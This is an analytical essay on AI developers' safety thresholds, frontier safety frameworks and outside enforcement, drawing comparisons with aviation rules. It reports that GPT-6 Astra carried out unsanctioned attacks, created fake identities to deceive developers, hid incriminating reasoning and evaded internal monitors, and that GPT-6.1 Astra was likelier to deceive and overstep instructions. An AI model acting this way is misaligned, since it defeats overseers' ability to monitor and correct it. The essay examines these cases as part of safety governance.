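The current approach depends more on judgement. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic now commits to publishing a risk report every three to six months, covering all its public models and the internal ones it thinks could add significant risk. On METR's trend, the time horizon would grow 1.8-fold to 3.2-fold between reports. Anthropic also publishes assessments when it releases a model, so the gaps between assessments are probably shorter for public models than for internal ones.

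In November 2026 Anthropic acted on a forecast instead of a test score. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic judged it had met the threshold for AI-assisted research doubling the pace at which AI capabilities improve, because of what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. A day before the company filed a statement of this judgment, the safety report for Claude Mythos 5.2 had said that model probably didn't meet the threshold.

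A forecast gives more warning than a test of a finished model, just as a flight crew works out in advance how much fuel it will have later. But the speed-up in AI progress is exceptionally hard to measure. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises an outside assessment by METR that put Anthropic's recent progress at about twice its earlier pace, with a range of 1.3 to 3. METR attributed most of the increase, but not all, to AI. A threshold of two lies well inside that range, so Anthropic could have crossed it some time ago or still be a long way off.

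Outsiders can't easily narrow the range. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Even people who had seen that evidence could plausibly interpret much of it in more than one way. Given this uncertainty, declaring the threshold met was the cautious choice.

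### How wide should the margin be?

Planners of extended flights allow for headwinds 5 per cent stronger than forecast. A margin this small is enough because aircraft measure the wind on every flight, which gives forecasters a very large record of their own errors. Engine records are also long, covering hundreds of thousands of hours for a single type. By contrast, Nguyen and Fithian had 26 AI models to work with, and a developer setting a margin for one dangerous ability may have only two or three relevant results.

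Suppose the developer with the 40-hour level of concern wants to allow for both three months of growth and a test that reads too low by a factor of 2.3. It has to multiply the two:

```
margin = 1.8 × 2.3 ≈ 4.1
trigger = 40 / 4.1 ≈ 10 hours
```

The trigger goes off more than seven months before models reach 40 hours if the test is accurate, and nearly a year before if the test reads 2.3 times too high. In that time, the developer might pay for safeguards nobody needs yet or keep a useful model from its customers.

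Better tests would reduce the uncertainty. When METR added more long tasks to its test, the upper limit for Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times. A developer that pays for better tests can wait longer before acting, much as an airline that monitors the condition of its engines can leave out the extra 5 per cent of fuel it would otherwise carry to allow for wear.

The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher gave the classic argument for caution in a 1974 paper on preserving natural areas. Wild land is hard to restore once a developer builds on it, but land left alone can still be built on later. When people expect to learn more about the land's value, keeping that choice open has a benefit of its own, now called option value. Building should therefore have to meet a higher standard than an ordinary comparison of expected costs and benefits.

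A company deciding whether to publish a model's weights is in a similar position. Suppose publication would bring $100 million in benefits, but there is a 10 per cent chance that the model has a dangerous ability, which would cause $600 million in harm. Publishing now has an expected value of $40 million, so it looks worthwhile. Waiting three months for a better test would reduce the benefits to $95 million.

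| Choice | Expected value |
| --- | --- |
| Publish now | $40 million |
| Wait, but learn nothing | $35 million |
| Wait for a perfect test | $85.5 million |
| Wait for a test that misses half of dangerous models | about $60 million |
| Wait for a test that also flags a quarter of safe models | about $39 million |

With a perfect test, waiting is worth more than twice as much as publishing immediately. But waiting has no advantage if the company learns nothing, and a test with enough errors in both directions is slightly worse than no test. The argument therefore supports a wide margin only if the developer uses the time to learn something.

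It also depends on the harm being irreversible. If the company offered the model only through its own app, it might be able to withdraw the model after $20 million of harm if it proved dangerous. If the dangerous model also produced $5 million in benefits before the withdrawal, releasing at once would be worth about $88.5 million, slightly more than waiting for the perfect test. This supports wide margins for weights, pathogens and other hazards that a rollback can't reverse, and narrower ones for faults such as rudeness.

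Critics of wide margins can reply that delay may also do irreversible harm. A patient who dies while a company withholds a useful medical model doesn't benefit from its later release. Koessler and colleagues treat the balance between false alarms and missed dangers as a value judgement that somebody has to make openly. The $600 million figure already reflects such a judgement. A company that estimated the harm at $200 million would publish at once unless the better test was very good.

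Separate thresholds for each hazard make false alarms more common. A developer that tests for ten hazards four times a year runs 40 tests, and if each has a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, it should expect two a year. Staff who have seen several may start to doubt the next alarm. A second, more careful test before any major step would help, provided the developer includes the extra time in its margin.

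### A trigger for hazards nobody listed

All the thresholds so far only work if somebody has anticipated the hazard. A catch-all trigger would have to measure something that changes when almost anything goes wrong. Flight crews use one when they compare the fuel burned with the gauge readings, which can reveal a leak before they know its source.

AI developers could make similar comparisons by checking whether a model's use of computing power, network connections and accounts matches the tasks that staff gave it. This might have led OpenAI to the message board its agents used for months, even though the board wasn't on anyone's list of hazards. It would be less likely to catch a harmful but authorised activity, such as flattering a user, because the model's resource use would still match its tasks.

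A developer could also reassess every hazard when general ability rises suddenly. Some researchers combine many tests into a single score, and a new model scoring far above the trend could trigger the review. Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of five hours, so a 3.6-month doubling time would have predicted about eight hours for Opus 4.6. The estimate was 12 hours, which is 50% higher, but eight hours was well within the range of error, so the difference may have been due to measurement error.

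*General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* makes the more basic objection that a higher score usually means a better model but doesn't show how much better. A small rise in score could reflect a large gain in ability or hardly matter, so a developer couldn't choose a jump of, say, ten points and expect it to mean the same thing each time. The developer might do better to repeat all its tests after any large increase in computation, any new tool or any surprising score.

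Reports from people could fill some of the remaining gaps. A developer could count complaints that fit no existing category, or objections from testers who can't explain what is wrong, such as those who felt the sycophantic GPT-4o was slightly off. These counts rise with the number of users and with news coverage, so the developer would need to compare them with normal levels for a similarly popular model.

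None of these triggers identifies the fault, so none can show which earlier version is free of it. Rolling back as soon as one goes off would often be a mistake. A brief pause or a limit on the model's tools is a better first response, because it does little harm if the alarm is false. The trigger can then be fairly sensitive, as long as somebody has the authority to impose the pause and the time to investigate.

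## Commitments made in advance and whether they are kept

Even a threshold that is triggered early enough has no effect unless someone at the company acts on it, often when acting is most expensive. Companies write frontier safety frameworks partly to commit to a response in advance. In 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic announced that they had reached thresholds in their own frameworks, so there is now some evidence of whether companies keep these commitments.

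### What three companies have promised

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July and appears to be the newest version. The OpenAI rows in the table below describe the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which the company applied to GPT-6 Astra. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting the framework by August 2026. The last row describes the third version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, from September 2025.

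| Company and hazard | Trigger | Required action | Deadline | State to return to | Who decides |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic: chemical and biological weapons | A model could significantly help people with basic technical training to make them | Keep protections at least as strong as the present ones | Continuous | None named | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
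| Anthropic: sabotage by misaligned AI | A model with wide access could plausibly make a later catastrophe much likelier | Publish its abilities, its tendencies and how staff monitor it | Reports every three to six months | None named | The same two people |
| Anthropic: AI speeding up AI research | Models could replace the research staff, or AI has probably doubled the pace of progress | Log all critical development work, test alignment, research stronger security | Reports every three to six months | None named | The same two people |
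| OpenAI: weapons, hacking, AI self-improvement | High capability | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk | Before release | None named | OpenAI's leadership, on its safety group's advice |
| OpenAI: the same hazards | Critical capability | Such safeguards during development as well | Once a model in development reaches the level | None named | The same |
| Google DeepMind: misuse, AI research, misalignment | A "critical capability level", with an earlier alert | A safety case that the risk is acceptable | Before general release, and sometimes before wide internal use | None named | An internal governance body |

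The column for a state to return to is empty. These companies can train and release a model without naming the version they would go back to, whereas a planner couldn't dispatch an extended flight without naming a diversion airport. The omission is partly reasonable because most of the thresholds concern ability, and a company usually wants to keep a capable model and add protection, which is a fix forward. It matters more for misalignment, where an earlier version may be safer to return to. A company could fill the gap fairly easily by naming the last released model that passed the same tests and keeping it ready to run.

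Most of the deadlines apply to a release or a document. Anthropic's policy, for example, gives the company 30 days to publish an analysis once it determines that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than any it has analysed publicly. The policy sets no deadline for changing how staff use that model.

None of the companies has a formal waiver, but they have other ways to relax or avoid their commitments. Anthropic's board can change the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, as long as the company publishes the new text by the day it takes effect. *OpenAI may 'adjust' its safeguards if rivals release 'high-risk' AI* (2025) reported that OpenAI may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without similar protections. In the February 2025 version of its framework, Google DeepMind wrote that its adoption of the measures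 might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones, whereas an airline can't carry less fuel just because a competitor does.

The December 2025 review *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria, and the scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent. A company that copied the best practice from each of the twelve would have scored only 52 per cent. Companies generally failed to specify the level of ability at which they would pause development. The review also found a gap in Meta's plans for withdrawing a released model. This gap is probably common, since no company in the table names a state to return to.

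Vague wording is another problem. The 2025 critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* judged the framework clearly better than its predecessor but "underspecified", objecting that its safeguards sections don't specify how confident OpenAI must be that the safeguards work. A fuel rule written that way would require an airline to carry enough fuel without specifying which failure to plan for or how much margin to leave.

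### GPT-6 Astra and the Critical level

OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* distinguishes two levels by the kind of harm a model could make possible. A model at the High level could amplify existing routes to severe harm, while one at the Critical level could open up new ones. OpenAI needs adequate safeguards before releasing a High model, and for a Critical model it also needs them during development, even if it never plans to release the model. Requiring safeguards during development makes sense for a model that could break out of a test environment, or be stolen and used, before release.

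Under the 2025 text, OpenAI also had to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified which safeguards would be good enough. It hadn't yet written that standard, so the framework had no rule for resuming development.

OpenAI published *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* on 7 August 2026, the day after it concluded that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra. On 1 September, it confirmed the level and described the safeguards it thought such a model required. It released Astra two days later, 27 days after the first announcement.

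In that time it paused some training, isolated its development systems more strictly and extended its monitoring, which Constantin reports raised computing costs by about 20 per cent. ITmedia NEWS's *OpenAI、「GPT-6 Astra」を一部組織向けに公開 サイバー能力が初の「Critical」に* (2026), a Japanese news report, adds that OpenAI limited the released version to defensive security work. It planned to release the stronger functions in stages to organisations in a programme for defenders.

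OpenAI probably kept its commitment, on a reasonable reading. Some smaller training continued throughout August, so the halt wasn't complete, but OpenAI hadn't yet confirmed that Astra was at the Critical level. The release didn't break the rule either, because the Critical level worked like the entry point of an extended flight, where the crew may continue if the airline has met extra conditions.

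The weakness is that OpenAI wrote the conditions, judged whether it had met them and made the final decision, all within four weeks and with a finished product waiting. An airline, by contrast, works out before a flight how much fuel the plane would need to divert after an engine failure.

The evidence on whether the safeguards were sufficient is mixed. In OpenAI's own simulation, Astra received about half as many serious flags as its predecessor. But Jackson reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models. Astra created fake identities to deceive developers and argued from fake accounts against accurate security reviews. It often seemed to know it was in a simulation, although it also attacked targets it had described as real.

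OpenAI also disclosed that Astra controls its written reasoning better than its predecessor did and is less likely to put incriminating information there. When testers told it to attempt certain kinds of sabotage, it sometimes evaded the company's internal monitors. OpenAI regards alignment as the main protection and monitoring as an extra layer. That order of priority is reasonable, but monitoring was getting weaker as the model reached the level where OpenAI most needed it.

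### The case for binding oneself

Supporters of firm commitments often cite the story of Odysseus, who wanted to hear the Sirens' song without steering his ship towards them. He had his crew tie him to the mast and told them to ignore any order to release him. A company that expects to be tempted by a launch can likewise restrict itself while it still judges clearly.

A firm promise also gets staff to prepare. If a company has promised not to train its next model without better security, its engineers have a reason to start improving security early. Anthropic calls this a "forcing function" and counts it among the past successes of its policy. A promise also gives rivals something to match. A company that would wait if the others did needs some assurance that they will.

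The main drawback of committing in advance is that the company may have to obey a bad rule. A pause that protects nobody still costs money and delays any good the model would have done.

Unlike Odysseus, who couldn't untie himself, a company that can amend its own framework can release itself from its commitments. An amendment takes time, needs the board's agreement and attracts attention, so the framework still restrains the company, but fairly weakly. It also matters whether people obey a rule while it is in force, and aviation has unusually good figures on that.

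### How often pilots obey a rule set in advance

An approach to landing is stable if the aircraft is at the right speed, on the right path and set up to land by a certain height, commonly 1,000 feet above the airport in cloud and 500 feet in clear weather. If it isn't, airlines require the crew to go around, which means breaking off the landing and climbing away to try again. This rule has several advantages that an AI threshold lacks. Pilots can read the relevant quantities on their instruments, they have practised the manoeuvre, and the airline chose the limit long before the flight.

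Flight crews rarely follow the rule to break off an unstable approach and go around. *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project* (Tzvetomir Blajev and William Curtis, 2017), published by the non-profit Flight Safety Foundation, reports that only about 3 per cent of unstable approaches end in a go-around. If 4 per cent of 100,000 approaches are unstable, crews should break off 4,000 landings, but at that rate they break off only about 120.

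Nearly all of those landings end safely, which is probably a large part of the problem, because a pilot who has landed from dozens of unstable approaches has some reason to think the rule too strict. But the foundation also estimated that going around could have prevented 83 per cent of the accidents it studied in which aircraft ran off a runway.

Managers contributed by doing little about the breaches, so crews came to see them as normal. The foundation therefore asked for limits that pilots would find realistic, as well as stricter discipline. It proposed a lower height for the compulsory go-around and earlier checks that prompt the crew to correct the approach. It wanted pilots to call out the aircraft's condition on the way down, and managers to track how often crews comply. It also recommended more training in going around, because the manoeuvre has its own dangers.

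AI companies could easily learn the same bad lesson. If a company launches a model despite a warning and nothing happens, staff will find the next warning easier to dismiss. Launches are also much rarer than landings, so a company could break its rule every time for years before anyone had enough cases to calculate a rate.

Anthropic has published a few small breaches of its own policy. The policy history in Anthropic (2026) includes a 2024 review of how well the company followed the first version. Staff finished one set of evaluations three days after the three-month limit. In one field, they hadn't designed the tests to establish the sixfold safety buffer that the policy mentioned. The company then extended the limit to six months and dropped the fixed buffer.

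Anthropic loosened its rule after breaking it, which looks bad, though the foundation recommended something similar for pilots. The three-day delay was probably harmless, and Anthropic's explanation that the short interval led to rushed tests is plausible. Dropping the buffer is harder to excuse, because the company's reason was that nobody could yet predict how large it should be, and that uncertainty is an argument for a wider buffer. The foundation also recommended tracking compliance more closely along with its looser limit, and Anthropic's policy now includes an outside review of its procedures about once a year.

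### Anthropic gives up its promise to pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the original policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced this with version 3.0, which separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it recommends for the whole industry. The recommendations are more demanding, and Anthropic writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

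Anthropic's main reason is that the danger depends on what every developer does. If one company stopped to improve its safeguards while others carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace of development, and the company that stopped would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic adds that it can't yet specify in detail which tests or protections future models will need, and that its earlier lists of required controls were too rigid.

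The argument about rivals depends on comparing the total risk with and without a pause, which the policy doesn't do. Suppose Anthropic's next model has a 1 per cent chance of contributing to a catastrophe and its rivals' models together have a 3 per cent chance. The total is about 4 per cent if everyone goes ahead and 3 per cent if Anthropic pauses, unless the pause makes the rivals more dangerous. The rivals' risk would have to rise by a third before pausing became the worse choice. That could happen if Anthropic's research and example make other companies much safer, but outsiders have little evidence either way.

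Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. In the first, it has a clear lead, meaning that it has, or will soon have, a model past its AI research threshold and there is clear evidence that no competitor soon will. It would then delay until it had a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it lost the lead. In the second, every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument, and Anthropic would delay until it could do the same.

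That leaves out a close race in which at least one company is careless, where a pause would be hardest and the pressure to cut corners greatest. This may also be the usual situation. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes chief executive Dario Amodei describing US frontier companies as "rarely more than a few months apart".

Holden Karnofsky's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) defends the change. Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic but was writing in a personal capacity, expected the move away from "binding ourselves to the mast" to upset some people. He points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. He concedes that people could easily have thought the promise was firmer.

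This account of the small print is fair, but the objection still stands. A promise restrains a company very little if it lapses when rivals don't match it and the company thinks they probably won't. People who took the headline literally had reason to feel misled.

Chris Painter, of the evaluator METR, told *TIME* magazine he worried that without a fixed tripwire, danger could increase gradually without ever setting off an alarm. A turn-back point is meant to trigger that alarm. Reports every few months can accurately describe a steady rise in risk without obliging anyone to act.

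GovAI was more favourable. It preferred honesty about a company's constraints to commitments the company wouldn't keep, and it valued the new reports, although they still rely largely on what Anthropic says about itself. It worried that other companies would treat the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises. It concluded that whether the update does more good than harm depends on how Anthropic carries it out and how other companies respond.

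The timing is open to two interpretations. Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared had not yet arisen, so it changed the rule before the rule had forced a pause, which is better than changing it during one. But the old commitment was getting closer to having an effect, because two weeks earlier the company had said that it was becoming increasingly difficult to rule out its AI research threshold, even though it judged that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't crossed it.

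### What happened when Anthropic reached a threshold

The new policy was in force in November 2026, when Anthropic filed its forecast-based finding that it had met the AI research threshold. Crossing the threshold could have stopped training under the old policy if safeguards weren't ready, but now it leads to more logging, security research, alignment testing and outside review. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom, and readers of the filing can't tell which future models Anthropic had in mind or how much acceleration it expected from them.

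METR, an outside evaluator, agrees in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Zinner reports that METR calculated from figures in Anthropic's private report that progress was 1.97 times the earlier pace, against a threshold of two. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the threshold hadn't been crossed by then.

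Anthropic had also revised the definition twice in the preceding months. In April it specified that the doubling referred to overall AI progress, not to researchers' productivity, which is easier to double. In July it added that a steady or slowing pace wouldn't count, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. Both changes ruled out broader readings under which Anthropic might have reached the threshold sooner.

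Anthropic may have changed the threshold because it had learned something or because the threshold had become inconvenient. The company says the threshold should detect the start of runaway self-improvement, and that this has proved hard to define. Its changelog gives reasons for each change, so outsiders can at least judge them. Anthropic also declared the narrower version met, which suggests it wasn't trying to avoid crossing the threshold, although by then crossing it no longer had major consequences for the company.

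Anthropic slowed down that autumn, though no rule required it to. Lotz reports that it delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure the weights and improve alignment. Amodei said no security incident had prompted the delay. In *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, Johnson (2026) describes the six weeks as a delay to release, but also quotes Amodei on separate decisions to postpone launches and limit internal use. Anthropic had held back some launches because its filters against misuse weren't good enough.

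These decisions support Anthropic's claim that it remains free to pause even when its policy doesn't require it, but they also show the limits of relying on that freedom. Amodei said the company could wait longer if it wasn't satisfied with its progress by January, but he didn't say what progress would be enough, so outsiders couldn't tell whether a restart was justified.

Anthropic has adopted one new rule, which it calls experimental, that comes closer to a preset limit. After training a model that "advances the frontier", it will wait 14 days before using the model in research to make later models more capable. That is about as long as METR needs for a full capability test, but much shorter than the 72 days Anthropic took to discover the false police tip. Testers will therefore probably catch the faults they look for during the wait but miss those that emerge only in use. EconoTimes' *Anthropic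 Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that the company also plans a wider policy on the pace of development.

### Why OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra

In late September 2026, OpenAI canceled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Jackson cites Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, who explained that in alignment tests the model was more likely than its predecessors to deceive people and to overstep its instructions to complete a task.

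The cancellation hurt OpenAI commercially. The news came the day before its annual developer event, and some users said they would switch to Anthropic. Jackson expected some people to call the cancellation a publicity stunt, but signs that investors were reacting badly to safety worries make that explanation less likely.

OpenAI seems to have made the decision by judgement rather than by a preset limit. The levels in its Preparedness Framework concern dangerous abilities, and it doesn't appear to have published a maximum score for deception or for exceeding a task. It had required Astra to pass an alignment test before staff could use it, but Jain explained the decision by comparing the new model with earlier ones and mentioned no pass mark. The decision does fit OpenAI's promise, made after the sycophantic GPT-4o update, to let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when other results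 looked good.

This is a point in favour of judgement, because a company without a published limit cancelled a major launch, while most pilots who exceed an explicit limit still land. But outsiders see only the cancellations that a company announces, not how many other models had worrying results and were released anyway, so one good decision doesn't show how reliable the process is.

OpenAI could turn the same reasoning into a rule against releasing a model that does worse than its predecessor on deception or on staying within its task. OpenAI would then not have to settle the difficult question of how much deception is acceptable in absolute terms. It would also have a model to return to, because the predecessor is still running and customers already use it.

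The rule would need a margin for chance. If the old model deceives testers in 20 of 1,000 test tasks and the new one in 22, the difference could easily be random. But if OpenAI let each model be up to 5 per cent worse than the last, the original model's tenth successor could be 63 per cent worse than the original. Comparing each new model with the best earlier one would prevent this drift, though it wouldn't help if all of them had learned to recognise the test.

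Cancelling a launch is also much easier than withdrawing a model. No customer depended on GPT-6.1 Astra, and it had done no harm to the public that a rollback couldn't undo. The decision shows that a pre-release gate can hold under commercial pressure. It is much less certain that OpenAI would withdraw a model as readily once a hundred million people relied on it.

### Enforcement from outside

Jackson thinks OpenAI made the right decision but argues that it shouldn't have been OpenAI's to make. A company has strong financial reasons to release the best model available, and its rivals may be less careful. OpenAI had also repeatedly failed to contain its models, and had apparently waited weeks to tell Australian officials that its agents had accessed government medical data. Jackson wants governments to assess models and decide whether they are safe enough to release.

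One reader replied that only the company that created a model can decide not to release it. A stronger objection is that officials know less about a model than its developer does, and might be slower to notice a fault or approve a repair. Aviation suggests a compromise. The FAA sets the fuel rules, approves each airline's maximum diversion time and watches engine shutdown rates, but leaves decisions about individual flights to dispatchers and captains. A regulator could similarly approve a company's thresholds and check that it acted on them, without judging every model.

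The European Union has gone furthest towards securing advance commitments. Its code of practice for general-purpose AI asks signatories to decide in advance what level of severe risk they would accept, and to go ahead with a model only if it stays within that level. If it doesn't, their options include withholding, restricting, withdrawing or recalling it. The code is voluntary, and Meta refused to sign it, but the AI Act behind it is law. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and to require them to restrict or withdraw a model.

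The code also has separate deadlines for different kinds of harm. A company must make its first report within two days of learning that its model may have seriously disrupted critical infrastructure. It has five days for a serious security breach such as the theft of model weights, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, property or rights. These deadlines are the nearest thing in current rules to per-hazard limits, but they apply to reports, not rollbacks, and they run only from when the company learns of the problem. Under such a rule, the false police tip could have gone unnoticed for 72 days without the company missing any deadline.

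California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The law makes it illegal for the first time for these developers to break their own published commitments. They must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, generally requires reports within 72 hours.

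However, the developer still writes the promise and can amend its framework if it publishes the new version with a justification, so the law gives a cautious legal department a reason to promise less. Anthropic deals with legal requirements such as SB 53 in separate compliance documents, so a breach of its Responsible Scaling Policy might not break the law. The $1 million penalty is also small, equal to the cost of about five hours of the hypothetical training run at $4.8 million a day.

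Anthropic has proposed a stricter federal law, but with a high bar for blocking a model. A draft that leaked in October would block models only if they threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). California uses the same figures in its definition of catastrophic risk. The figures are definite, but someone would have to estimate the harm before it happened, and the estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

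In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) sets out five principles for legislation, including outside testing, evaluators who work inside the companies and a limit on how fast AI may speed up its own development. Johnson reports that Amodei prefers pauses in training to limits on computing power, because a pause that lasts until the safeguards are ready rewards companies for building them. A federal centre for AI standards could decide when a pause was warranted. A required pause would also stop Anthropic's rivals, which would address the reason Anthropic gave for abandoning its promise.

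The proposal's details need examining because it comes from a company that the law would regulate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, considers even Anthropic's idea of good practice "woefully inadequate". But he agrees with Amodei that a federal law should leave states free to go further and shouldn't weaken companies' liability for the harm they cause. Both also think liability isn't enough by itself. It may deter a company from careless releases, but a court can award damages only after the harm, perhaps years after the last useful moment for a rollback.

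External auditors may be in place before any new law. In September 2026, companies signed a set of voluntary commitments with President Trump called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Under the accord, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire external auditors by 31 December. Reuters, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), reports that minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, so some auditors may start work before anyone has settled what they should check.

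Auditors will also have trouble checking promises as vague as the ones in the table. An auditor could easily check whether a company restored a named earlier model within 24 hours of a particular test result. To check whether it had "sufficiently" reduced a risk, the auditor would have to make that judgement again, probably with less information than the company had. METR had unusually wide access to Anthropic's data and still couldn't publish much of the evidence behind its conclusions.
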